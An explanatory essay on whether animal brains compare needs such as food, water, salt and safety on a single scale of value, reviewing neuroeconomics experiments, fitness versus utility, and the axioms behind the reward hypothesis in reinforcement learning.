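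They propose new roles for dopamine and opioids to fit this theory. Dopamine turns bodily processes up, opioids turn them down, and motivation and reward follow from the effect on the body's energy use. They support this with findings on digestion, breathing, immunity, temperature and sex. For example, dopamine makes breathing faster and deeper, while opioids suppress it. Many of these findings fit the proposed roles, but they do not show that animals learn from saving energy. Dopamine and opioids could have opposite effects on the lungs and the gut even if reward depended on something else.

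Salt is a good test because it supplies no energy. Cohen and Atzil could say that salt is rewarding because it saves energy, since a shortage of sodium sets off responses in the hormones and kidneys that use energy, and eating salt ends them. That may be partly true, but the energy they use need not be proportional to the danger of the shortage. An animal short of sodium needs the sodium itself, to maintain its blood volume and keep its nerves working. If it saved the same energy by shutting down the responses, it would still be short of sodium and would lose it faster.

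An experiment could test this by letting some sodium-depleted rats press a lever for salt and others press it for a drug that stops the energy-consuming response to depletion without supplying sodium. If the value of a reward depends only on the energy it saves, salt and the drug should be about equally rewarding whenever they save the same amount. If the rats work for salt but not for the drug, energy is not enough to explain the reward. Another difficulty for the energy account is that dopamine neurons respond to salt before the body can have saved any energy, so the brain would have to predict the saving from the taste. Keramati and Gutkin's theory also needs a prediction from taste, but of sodium rather than energy saved.

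Another weakness is that knowing whether a process has gone up or down does not tell us whether the animal is getting what it needs. Cohen and Atzil list evidence that dopamine makes the kidneys excrete more sodium and water, and they count this as turning a process up. This helps an animal that has eaten too much salt but harms one that is short of it. The dopamine that acts in the kidney also need not come from the midbrain neurons that respond to the taste of salt.

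Even when an animal needs energy, saving it is not always best. In Brodin and colleagues' simulation, birds did better by using more energy at night once food was plentiful, because staying warm made them safer. Energy was valuable to them because it helped them survive, and its value fell as food became easier to find. Cohen and Atzil may still be right that the brain tracks energy use and learns from it. But energy would then be one need among several, and something else would have to determine how much it matters relative to salt or safety.

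### What the animal has to calculate

Brodin and colleagues divided fat into 100 levels, temperature into 20 and weather into 2, and followed them over 28,896 five-minute periods. The computer had to find the best action for each of about 116 million combinations. Adding the bird's water in 20 levels would make more than 2 billion. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) argues that no animal can keep working out how every action will affect its survival and reproduction, because the amount of computation grows at least exponentially as the situation becomes more complex. Animals have to limit the information they use and rely on approximations.

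Animals don't have to calculate reproductive value for it to explain their behaviour. A vole only needs to fear hawks. If voles inherit different degrees of fear, those whose fear comes closest to the best trade-off will tend to leave the most offspring, and later voles will resemble them. McNamara and colleagues show that, far from the end of winter, the value to a bird of one level of fat relative to another no longer depends on how much winter is left or on conditions in spring. A bird that inherited a fixed response to its fat level and the time of day could then do about as well as one that planned ahead.

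Simple rules also go wrong in ways a real calculation would not. Some birds prefer to sit on the largest egg in the nest, which probably serves them well in the wild, but in experiments they will try to incubate objects far too big to be eggs. In a subtler case, starlings seemed to compare food sources by working out the rate for each reward separately and then averaging the rates (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1996). Theory predicted that they would divide the average amount of food by the average time it took to get.

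Suppose one source gives a unit of food after 5 seconds, and another gives a unit after either 2 or 10 seconds, with equal probability. The second source takes 6 seconds on average, so the first provides more food in the long run. But the second source's two possible rates, 0.5 and 0.1 units per second, average 0.3, which is higher than the first source's rate of 0.2. A bird that averages the rates will therefore choose the source that gives it less food. The bird's currency differs from the theorist's, but the theorist's is still useful for judging how well the bird does.

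### When fitness and utility match

An animal that always maximized its reproductive value would have consistent preferences, so an economist could describe it as maximizing utility. Houston and Rosenström point out that an animal that maximizes utility does not necessarily maximize its reproductive value. An animal can have consistent preferences for things that reduce its number of offspring, and the economist will assign utilities to those as well.

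Even survival can be an incomplete measure of fitness. Houston and Rosenström discuss researchers who fed honeybees different amounts, recorded how many survived 6 or 24 hours of starvation, and used the results as a utility function. But a worker bee's contribution to later generations depends on the growth of its colony, so its survival is only part of its reproductive value.

Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, distinguishes two claims behind the idea that fitness and utility are nearly the same. The first, which Schulz accepts, is that they often rank options in similar orders, though the correlation is closer in some areas of life than in others. Animals that prefer nourishing food will tend to eat it and leave more offspring, so the preference will spread if it is heritable. In people, a taste for popular or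 entertaining things can also spread, even if it does nothing for reproduction.

Utilities can rank outcomes in the same order as fitness and still predict different choices under risk. Suppose three outcomes have fitness values of 0, 5 and 7, and an animal's utilities for them are 0, 3 and 10. If the animal can have either the middle outcome for certain or a coin flip between the best and the worst, the certain outcome has the higher expected fitness (5 against 3.5), but the coin flip has the higher expected utility (5 against 3). For the two measures to agree on all such choices, differences in utility must be proportional to differences in fitness. Unlike utility, reproductive value also has a natural zero (no more offspring) and a natural unit (one offspring), so it can be compared between animals.

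The second claim is that biologists and economists use fitness and utility in the same way, since natural selection favours the fittest trait and a rational agent chooses the option with the highest utility. Schulz finds this claim more doubtful because selection works by small improvements and can get stuck at a trait that is only better than similar traits, while the ideal agent of economics compares all the options and chooses the best.

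He sees a deeper difference in how the two sciences treat attempts to change the values themselves. Prairie dogs that face extreme swings in temperature can dig tunnels where the temperature is steadier, instead of evolving tougher bodies. Biologists call this niche construction and do not object to counting it as a success. People who cannot get what they want sometimes stop wanting it. Economists and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, and most are suspicious of it.

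One reason may be that tunnels do not change how biologists measure a prairie dog's success, which is still by its surviving offspring. Someone who stops wanting a better job, however, changes the preferences by which their utility is measured. They are doing well by their new preferences but not by their old ones, and the concept of utility gives no basis for choosing between the two. The same problem arises with drive when cocaine raises a rat's setpoint. Reproductive value avoids it because needing more cocaine does not in itself give a rat more offspring.

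## Whether the brain compares options on a single scale of value

An animal that needs both food and water has to decide which to seek first, because it can't go to both at once. It makes this decision without calculating its reproductive value. In 1975 the animal behaviour researchers David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that an animal in this position must rank its needs, and that ranking them requires a common currency, a single scale for comparing different goods or needs.

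An animal clearly needs to rank its options, but it doesn't need a single scale of value to do so. It could follow a fixed order of priority, fleeing before it drinks and drinking before it eats. Or the brain circuits for different needs could inhibit each other until one suppresses the rest. The mice that had to choose between a food spout and a water spout behaved much like a simulation that never calculated a value for either.

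A fixed order can't explain choices that depend on amounts, though. If an animal will put up with a little cold for good food but not a lot of cold, neither warmth nor food always comes first, and the ranking must depend on how much of each is at stake. Much of the evidence for a common currency therefore comes from experiments in which people or animals give up some of one thing to get more of another.

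### Pleasure as the currency

Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, proposed that the brain ranks options by pleasure. The pleasantness of warmth or sugar depends on the state of the body, an effect called alliesthesia. Someone who does whatever feels best overall will therefore tend to put the more urgent need first, without comparing the needs themselves.

He and his colleagues tested this by setting sensations against each other. In one experiment, lightly dressed people walked on a treadmill in a climate chamber. In some sessions the experimenters set both the slope and the temperature, and the walkers rated the pleasantness of each separately. In other sessions the walkers could adjust one of the two, and they tended to choose the combinations whose two ratings had added up to the highest total. Other people held a painful half-sitting position against a wall for longer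 when they were paid more per second. Rats with plenty of ordinary chow in a warm shelter ran through a freezing passage to reach tastier food.

The treadmill experiment is the most informative, because people's ratings in one session predicted what they did in another. Cabanac measured animals' pleasure by their choices, so the rats in the cold would have counted as maximizing pleasure whatever they did. An independent measure, such as the facial reactions that Berridge scored, could show that they were not. In other experiments, interfering with the hypothalamus made rats eat without increasing their pleasure reactions, and cocaine users pressed a button for a dose that they believed was a placebo. Pleasure may settle many conflicts between needs, but it can't settle all of them.

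### Neurons that follow value

Neuroeconomists study the brain processes behind economic choices. Instead of pleasure, they use a more neutral quantity, subjective value, which they infer from trade-offs. In the best-known experiment, from 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys different amounts of two juices. The monkeys generally preferred grape juice to apple juice, but would take the apple juice if there was enough of it. Harvard University's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that chooses one unit of grape juice as often as three units of apple juice, so each unit of grape juice is worth three times as much to it.

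While the monkeys chose, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three kinds of cell. "Offer value" cells followed the value of one particular juice on offer, "taste" cells showed which juice the monkey had chosen, and "chosen value" cells followed the value of the chosen juice, whichever it was. If one unit of grape juice is worth three of apple juice to a monkey, a chosen value cell should respond equally to two units of grape juice and six of apple juice. The neurons' responses didn't depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared or which way the monkey had to look to get it. Other variables, such as the difference between the two values or their total, explained the neurons' activity less well.

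In later experiments, neurons in this region also responded to the delay before a drink, its probability and the effort needed to get it. Male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that the neurons' activity tracked the value implied by this trade.

Brain imaging suggests something similar in people. In *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods* (2009), Chib and colleagues scanned people while they made real purchases. According to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes, reflected how much people would pay, whether for snacks, trinkets or money. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* describes a meta-analysis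 in which only this region was linked to the value of every type of reward when each type was examined separately.

In *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards* (2011), people played for money and for apple juice, with the risk of losing money or getting a salty drink instead. The brain activity for the two kinds of reward overlapped only partially. Even complete overlap would not prove that the same neurons respond to both, because the smallest spot that a scanner can distinguish contains many neurons, and some could respond to food while others respond to money.

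This evidence is all correlational, and WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa's present institution, acknowledges that the 2006 recordings could not show that these signals led to the choice. Better evidence comes from cases where the region is damaged or shut down. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex who, when choosing between combinations of foods, were more likely than other people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to shut down a similar region in mice choosing between juices. The relative value of the juices then changed erratically, and the mice's choices became less consistent.

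Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, tried to separate the comparison of values from the values themselves. They offered two monkeys one juice and then another, and passed a very weak current through the orbitofrontal cortex during one of the offers. In 49 sessions, the current was on during the first offer, and the monkeys chose about as consistently as usual. In 42 sessions, it was on during the second offer, and their choices became more variable, but the average exchange rate between the juices stayed about the same. The monkeys could compare the offers only after seeing the second one, so the current seems to have disturbed the comparison. They didn't make more errors or respond more slowly, as they might have if they had merely lost interest.

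### What a correlation with value can show

These experiments are strong evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex helps monkeys choose between juices. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv doubt that it does so by representing value, which they define as a single number for an item's worth that can be compared across all kinds of goods. They borrow an analogy from the economist Milton Friedman: a good billiards player makes shots as if he had mastered geometry, although he need not know any. Monkeys might likewise choose as if they were comparing values, without representing those values in the brain.

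Their main objection is that experimenters infer value from the animal's choices, so anything that influences those choices will be correlated with the inferred value. A more valuable juice also attracts more attention and makes the monkey respond more vigorously, so a neuron that tracks attention or vigour could look like one that tracks value. Experimenters can control for some of these factors, but not for shifts of attention they can't see.

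Neurons might also represent what the options are instead of what they're worth. Suppose a monkey knows only three options, and each neuron responds to them in a more or less arbitrary pattern. By chance, some neurons will respond most to the best option and least to the worst, and others will do the reverse. Hayden and Niv note that recordings do contain neurons of both kinds, along with a majority that show no relation to value.

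In 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found that neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that the neurons represent preferences between the options at hand, not the worth of each. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai instead explain it by range adaptation. They argue that a neuron spreads its limited range of firing rates over whatever values are currently available, much as a voltmeter can switch from a 100-volt scale to a 1-volt scale. They also cite their own finding that neurons that respond to apple juice do so in the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water.

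With range adaptation, the neurons for apple juice and those for grape juice could adapt to different ranges. If the brain then simply compared their firing rates, a monkey's preference between the juices would change whenever the range of one juice changed. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) found that preferences did not change, and concluded that the brain corrects for the adaptation somewhere in the decision circuit. So the circuit as a whole might represent fixed amounts of value, even though a firing rate by itself doesn't.

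Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value, they should respond to two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice together as they do to one offer of 0.10 millilitres, even when the monkey has never seen the combination. This test would rule out neurons that only recognize familiar pictures, but neurons that track the volume of juice would still pass. To test for a common currency, the new combination should mix different goods that the animal has shown it values equally.

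Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues came close to this by offering monkeys bundles of two drinks. They found neurons that responded alike to different bundles that a monkey valued equally. When the monkeys had drunk their fill of one drink, their preferences and the neurons' responses changed together. This is better evidence of a common scale than a response to one juice at a time, though attention could still follow the value of the bundle and explain the responses.

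An animal can learn to choose well without storing the value of each option. In the actor-critic, a well-known learning algorithm, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation overall. The actor becomes more inclined to repeat actions that yield more reward than the critic predicted, and less inclined to repeat those that yield less. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the actor's inclinations might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor then chooses perfectly, but one could not tell from its inclinations that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

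People sometimes choose as though they had learned in this way. Hayden and Niv describe a 2015 experiment in which people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to pick the one from the losing pair. That option had been the right choice in its own pair, so they had evidently learned to choose it without learning what it was worth.

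Hayden and Niv claim only that the brain often doesn't need to calculate values, not that it never does. A person dying of thirst should obviously take an orange rather than a car, and nobody has to calculate the value of relieving thirst to see this. Hayden and Niv also concede that reinforcement learning models in a sense assume a common currency, because the critic has to add up rewards of different kinds.

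### Choosing without a universal standard

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and suggest that no universal scale of value exists. They call two values incommensurable if there is no higher scale on which to compare them. In their account, one thing can be better than another only by a particular standard, which they call a covering value.

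Walasek and Brown give the example of a university choosing between two candidates for a job. Candidate A has a teaching score of 4 out of 10 and an h-index, a measure of research based on how often other researchers cite someone's work, of 62. Candidate B has a teaching score of 7 and an h-index of 40. Walasek and Brown argue that there is no answer to whether 22 points of h-index are worth more than 3 points of teaching, because research and teaching are different covering values and there is no common measure of "academic quality" behind them.

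If that is right, knowing the size of a difference is useless for trading one covering value against another. All that matters is which option ranks higher on each. A chooser can then decide by one standard alone, or count the standards on which each option wins. Counting can lead to trouble, as their example of three apartments shows:

| | Rent | Location | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | worst | best | middle |
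| Apartment 2 | best | middle | worst |
| Apartment 3 | middle | worst | best |

Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size. Apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent. But apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size, so the preferences are circular.

With more criteria, the presence of a losing option can decide which of the others wins. In another of their examples, apartment 1 has the best average rank on seven criteria when there are three apartments, but if apartment 2 is removed, apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on four of the seven. Walasek and Brown connect this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining several voters' rankings into one can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. They treat one person's criteria like voters, and they think the same limit explains the kinds of inconsistent choices that experiments so often find.

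The monkeys' choices are a problem for this view if we apply it to them directly. Grape juice ranks higher on taste and apple juice on quantity, whether the monkey can have two units of apple juice or four. Ranks alone can't explain why it takes the grape juice when offered two units of apple juice and the apple juice when offered four. Walasek and Brown could answer that taste and quantity both contribute to one covering value, how good a drink is, and that trade-offs within a covering value are allowed. That is a fair reply, but it means we can learn little from the juice experiments about choices between different needs.

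Ranks can also carry more information than they do in the apartment example. In one theory that Walasek and Brown favour, people judge an income by comparing it with others they can recall. If they recall two lower incomes and six higher ones, its relative rank is 2 out of 8, or 0.25. With enough remembered examples, such ranks can distinguish small differences from large ones. Someone who weighed a rank of 0.8 for quality against a rank of 0.2 for cheapness would be using something very like a common scale from 0 to 1.

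Walasek and Brown argue that a person wants fries at one time and a sorbet at another because the covering value has changed, not because hunger and thirst have a common measure. The mice at the two spouts fit this description quite well, since one need at a time seemed to govern their choices. But thirst was more likely to govern them when it was greater relative to hunger. Walasek and Brown have no higher standard to explain which covering value comes first, and say that the order must arise in some other way. If the order depends on the relative strength of the two needs, the brain is comparing those needs, even if it never compares food with water.

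### Learning, choosing and deciding which system to follow

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, argues that critics attack too simple a version of the theory. On his account, a common currency must represent how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. The brain need not consult this scale at the moment of choice.

The brain might use a single scale of value while learning. Algorithms such as the actor-critic adjust an animal's inclinations according to how much reward follows its actions, and that reward has to combine nourishment, safety and whatever else matters to the animal. Sripada concludes that all reinforcement learning relies on such a common currency. Some algorithms use it only to learn what to do, which makes choosing faster.

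The scale might rank decision-making systems in the brain instead of options. Suppose a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system selects B without assigning values. The two outputs can't be compared directly, but the brain could work out which system is better to follow from how accurate each has been and how much time and effort it takes. Sripada cites experiments in which the chance of a larger reward made people plan more, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. If people simply planned more whenever the stakes were high, they would have done so in the other tasks too.

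Sripada treats heuristics, or mental shortcuts, similarly. Someone choosing a car might eliminate every model without the feature that matters most to them, then do the same with the next most important feature until one car remains. He concedes that this person does not choose between the cars by their overall value. But they may have learned from experience that the shortcut gives good results for little effort, in which case value explains why they used it.

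He also distinguishes the number that a brain calculates from the utility that an economist infers. The economist's utility exists only if preferences satisfy the axioms of consistency, but a brain can calculate values inconsistently. Suppose people are evenly divided between job candidate A, who has a good personality, and candidate B, who works hard. If a third candidate much like A joins the list, A loses many supporters and B loses hardly any. Sripada explains this with a model in which candidates accumulate value as attention moves back and forth between personality and work ethic. When attention is on work ethic, only B gains value. When it is on personality, A and the third candidate both gain, and small random differences decide which of them comes out ahead. The model places all the candidates on one scale, but their positions on it depend on which other candidates are available.

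These distinctions answer some of the objections, but they change the theory's claims. McFarland and Sibly wanted to know how an animal with several needs decides what to do now. A currency used only in learning can't fully answer that, because needs change after learning. An actor that learned to press the food lever while hungry will still be inclined to press it when thirsty. To avoid this, it would need separate inclinations for different combinations of hunger and thirst, either learned from experience or generalized from similar states. A stored inclination also can't explain why the rats that had always avoided the salt lever approached it as soon as they were short of sodium.

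A scale for ranking systems helps an animal decide whether to plan or follow a habit, but not whether to eat or drink. And if one system has led the animal to food and the other to water, the animal can't tell which system has been more useful until it has some way to compare food with water.

Separating the brain's calculation from the economist's utility lets the theory explain a wider range of behaviour, but the theory then offers less support for reading a stable measure of an animal's needs from its brain. If an option's position on the scale depends on what else is on offer, a drink has no fixed worth in food, even for an animal whose needs stay the same. An observer couldn't measure the exchange rate in one choice and rely on it in the next.

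Sripada says the theory would be false if evidence overturned most or all of the mechanisms he describes, and he admits that the evidence for those mechanisms isn't decisive. His case that the brain uses single scales in many places is fairly strong. It is much less clear that these are all the same scale, which we would need to know before treating one number as the common measure of an animal's needs.

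### Separate values for separate needs

A brain could also learn about each need separately and combine the results only when it has to choose. Beren Millidge, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues published a model of this kind in 2024, which they call reward bases. For each type of reward $i$, such as food or water, the animal learns how much of it to expect in a situation $s$. It does so from a prediction error for that type alone:

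$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s).$$

Here $r_i$ is the amount of that reward it has just received, $V_i(s)$ is what it expected, $V_i(s')$ is what it expects from the next situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. To choose, it weights each expectation by its present need for that type of reward, $m_i$, and adds them up:

$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s).$$

Suppose one lever gives 3 units of food, and another gives 1 unit of food and 2 of water. If the animal is hungry and gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2, the levers are worth 3 and 1.4. If it becomes thirsty and the weights are reversed, they are worth 0.6 and 2.2, and it switches levers without any new experience. An animal that stored only the totals, 3 and 1.4, would keep pressing the first lever until new experience changed them. The model can explain the rats' sudden interest in the salt lever in the same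 way, if the weight for salt is negative when they have enough sodium and positive when they don't.

This model, like older ones that multiply the size of a reward by the need for it, overvalues meals that are far too big unless the weight on the reward falls as the animal eats. The formula for drive avoids this problem.

The model predicts that some dopamine neurons should respond more to errors about food and others more to errors about water. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed a small set of recordings from a single monkey and found that some neurons responded most to signals for food and others to signals for drinks, although the neurons also reflected the overall value of the reward. Mamaligas and colleagues found that overlapping sets of dopamine neurons respond to cues for food and for water, which is compatible with the prediction as long as the neurons differ in how strongly they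 respond to each.

Rats that had eaten their fill of one food released less dopamine in response to that food but not to the other, which also suggests that the brain tracks different rewards separately. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai acknowledge that in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, different cells respond to the amount of food and to the delay before it arrives, whereas in monkeys both affect the same cells. Kuwabara and colleagues have since found cells in mice that encode the values of individual juices, but unlike the monkeys' cells, they depend on where the juice is. In people, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher found areas where activity tracked the value of only food or only money, and part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex where it tracked both.

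The reward bases model keeps values in separate channels but still adds them into one sum, so separate channels are compatible with a common currency. The model combines values when choosing, whereas Sripada's fast learners combine rewards while learning and need no scale when they choose. The weights $m_i$ serve as exchange rates between needs, but the model doesn't explain how a brain arrives at the right ones, and neither does the formula for drive. A brain might have inherited weights that worked well for its ancestors, but those weights would depend on the conditions in which the ancestors lived.

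### When a common scale is worth having

Spurrett (2014) points out in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* that scientists have proposed many different things as the common currency, including pleasure and pain, and biological fitness. Some of these currencies describe the pattern in an animal's choices, while others are supposed to be part of the process that produces those choices. Fitness can be a currency in the descriptive sense even if no brain represents it.

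Whether evolution would build a common scale of value into the brain depends on how useful the scale would be. Sripada argues that without one, storing trade-offs soon becomes unmanageable as the number of goods grows. With ten kinds of good, an animal would need to store 45 exchange rates, one for each pair, but only ten values if it used a common scale. When it became thirsty, it would have to change all nine exchange rates that involve water, whereas with a common scale it would change only the value of water.

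For an animal with few needs and few things it can do, this saving hardly matters, and fixed rules can work well. Spurrett's evolutionary argument for preferences applies to animals with many ends competing for the use of the same body. Even for these animals, the argument depends on which designs were available to natural selection and on the resources needed to produce and use representations of value. Spurrett observes that no animal values everything it encounters completely and consistently on a common scale, as animals would if such a scale were always worth the resources it required.

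A honeybee swarm can choose a new home without any bee working out the full value of even one site. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, including size, safety from predators and exposure to wind. Hayden and Niv explain that each scout checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately, before signalling to the other bees how good the site seemed. Support for a site then attracts more support, until one site wins out over the others.

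Walasek and Brown likewise suggest that evolution may have given people a liking for high-calorie drinks and another for symmetrical faces, but no way to trade one against the other. People rarely have to choose between the two. But animals must choose between food, water and warmth many times a day, and the amounts at stake keep changing, so if animals have a common scale for anything, it is most likely for these needs. They may not use such a scale when a predator appears, because a vole that stopped to weigh the danger from a hawk against its hunger might be killed before it decided.

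## Whether several vital needs can be expressed as one number

An observer might be able to rank an animal's possible futures with one number even if no brain compares food with water on a single scale, because that depends on the ranking rather than on the animal's brain.

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward, an idea that researchers call the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of things that an agent observes and does. The ranking also covers gambles between histories, since the results of an action are often uncertain. A single reward can represent the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

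1. Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
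5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on the event.

The first four are the consistency axioms that let an economist work out a rat's utility for half a drink. They are enough to give every whole history a utility. The fifth lets us split that utility into separate rewards, each of which depends only on the latest event. If $r(e)$ is the reward for an event, $\gamma(e)$ its factor and $h$ everything that happens afterwards, then

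$$u(e,h) = r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u(h).$$

The axioms apply to an animal's goal rather than to its choices, so an animal that chooses inconsistently may still have a goal that satisfies the axioms but pursue it badly.

The fifth axiom seems to fail for any animal whose needs change, unless the description of each event includes the state of the body. Suppose an animal prefers food to water, but prefers water after a salty meal. Putting the salty meal first reverses the ranking, which multiplying a difference by a factor from 0 to 1 cannot do. Including the body's state makes water for a dehydrated animal a different event from water for one that has drunk its fill, so the two can have different rewards. The formula for drive already works this way, and Bowling and colleagues describe a similar remedy for goals that depend on what an agent did earlier.

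Changing needs therefore do not rule out a single reward. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept this in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, and also accept that having several needs does not by itself rule one out. But they think living things violate completeness and independence.

### Comparing every pair of outcomes

Completeness requires an animal to find a meal better than a drink, worse, or equally good. We can tell whether the animal finds them equally good or cannot rank them by making the meal slightly larger. If the two were equally good, the larger meal should now be better than the drink. If the animal still cannot rank them, they were not equally good.

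*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who represents a goal with a reward has already assumed that the values involved have a common measure. People who believe, as Walasek and Brown do, that some values lack one will therefore not accept that a reward can represent every goal.

Hamidi and Deacon use evolution to argue against completeness. They say that grass and grasshoppers live in different niches, and that there is no fact about which is better. In their view, an organism's ultimate goal is to persist and replicate. It either succeeds or fails, and this pass-or-fail test does not rank all the ways of succeeding.

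This may be right about species, but a grasshopper needs to rank only its own possible futures, not compare its life with that of grass. A pass-or-fail test gives a crude but complete ranking, in which all the futures that pass are equally good and better than all those that fail. Brodin and colleagues scored their simulated birds this way, by whether they survived the winter.

### A break-even risk of death

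Suppose a large meal is better than a small one, and a small meal is better than death. The continuity axiom then requires some gamble between the large meal and death to be as good as the small meal. The risk of death may be one in a million, but it cannot be zero. Someone who thinks that no meal is worth any extra risk of death has to reject the axiom.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that if one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs everything else, and the other axioms for gambles still hold, then ranking gambles takes two numbers. The first is the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second is the expected utility if the agent avoids it. The second matters only when gambles tie on the first. They were thinking mainly of safety failures in artificial agents, but for an organism the obvious example is death. Two units of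 food with no risk would then be better than a thousand units with a one-in-a-million risk of death.

A single number cannot reproduce this ranking, because the extra food will outweigh a small enough probability of dying, however large a penalty we attach to death.

An animal with this ranking would still leave its burrow to feed whenever hunger was more dangerous than the hawk, because starvation is death too. But it would never accept a higher risk of death in order to mate. Natural selection can favour taking that risk, because an animal that dies loses only the finite number of offspring it would otherwise have had. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

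### A limit on average risk

Under the independence axiom, a thirsty animal that prefers water to food should also prefer a coin flip between water and nothing to a coin flip between food and nothing. The two flips differ only in what the animal gets when it wins.

Hamidi and Deacon think that needs violate this axiom because they have lethal limits. An animal has to keep its temperature within bounds, so they regard this need as a constraint to satisfy instead of a quantity to maximize. Their example is the goal of gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget".

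Suppose an animal tries to gather as much food as it can while keeping its average risk at or below 0.5, where risk is the share of the day it spends in the open. Under plan A it forages in the open all day, for a risk of 1. Under plan B it stays in cover all day, for a risk of 0. It can also flip a coin each morning to choose between them.

| Plan | Average food | Average risk | Within the limit? |
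|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | No |
| B | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin flip between A and B | 6 | 0.5 | Yes |

B is better than A, because A breaks the limit. The coin flip between A and B is better than B, because it brings more food and stays within the limit. But these two rankings violate independence. B is equivalent to a coin flip that gives B on either side. The flip between A and B replaces one of those Bs with A, and since A is worse than B, independence implies that the flip is worse than B.

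The example also violates continuity. The coin flip is better than B and B is better than A, so continuity requires some gamble between the coin flip and A to be exactly as good as B. But adding any chance of A to the coin flip pushes the average risk above 0.5, which makes the gamble worse than B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate both axioms.

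*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains why a penalty for risk cannot replace the limit. An agent with a limit on an average sometimes needs to randomize, which an agent with a single reward never needs to do. Suppose we subtract $\lambda$ units of food for each unit of risk, so that plan A is worth $10-\lambda$ and plan B is worth 2. The animal should always choose A if $\lambda$ is below 8 and always choose B if it is above 8. At exactly 8, both plans and every mixture of them are worth 2, so the animal has no reason to flip the coin instead of choosing A every day.

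A lethal limit probably does not apply to an average, though. The same blog post has a second example, which we can restate as foraging. An animal wakes up each day in a dangerous place or a safe one. In the dangerous place it can hide, which changes nothing, or feed, which gains a unit of food and loses a unit of safety. In the safe place it gains one unit of each. It wants as much food as possible without letting its average safety fall below zero. If it wakes up in the dangerous place on three days out of four, it should feed there on a third of those days. If it wakes up there on half of all days, it should feed there every time.

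So the danger the animal should accept in one place depends on how often it wakes up in the other. This makes sense for harm that the body can undo, such as eating too much salt one day and excreting it the next, but not for a lethal limit, because an animal that dies of overheating cannot recover later. If the limit applied to each day separately, the coin flip would break it whenever A came up, so B would be better than the coin flip, as independence requires.

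Evolutionary theory suggests another reply. If danger matters only because it lowers the chance of surviving to reproduce, it can be measured as a loss of expected offspring, and the animal does not need a separate limit on risk. Suppose plan B leaves the animal with 1 expected offspring, while plan A kills it 70 per cent of the time and leaves it with 3 if it survives. Plan A then gives 0.9 expected offspring, and a coin flip between the two plans gives 0.95. The coin flip can never be better than both plans, because its value is the average of theirs. Expected offspring therefore satisfies independence, so one number is enough.

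Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that maximizing the average of any reward automatically satisfies independence. Their argument therefore depends on the survival budget being part of the animal's goal, not just a rule of thumb that usually helps it reproduce. If an animal randomized in exactly the proportions needed to stay within a limit, that would be some evidence that the budget is part of its goal.

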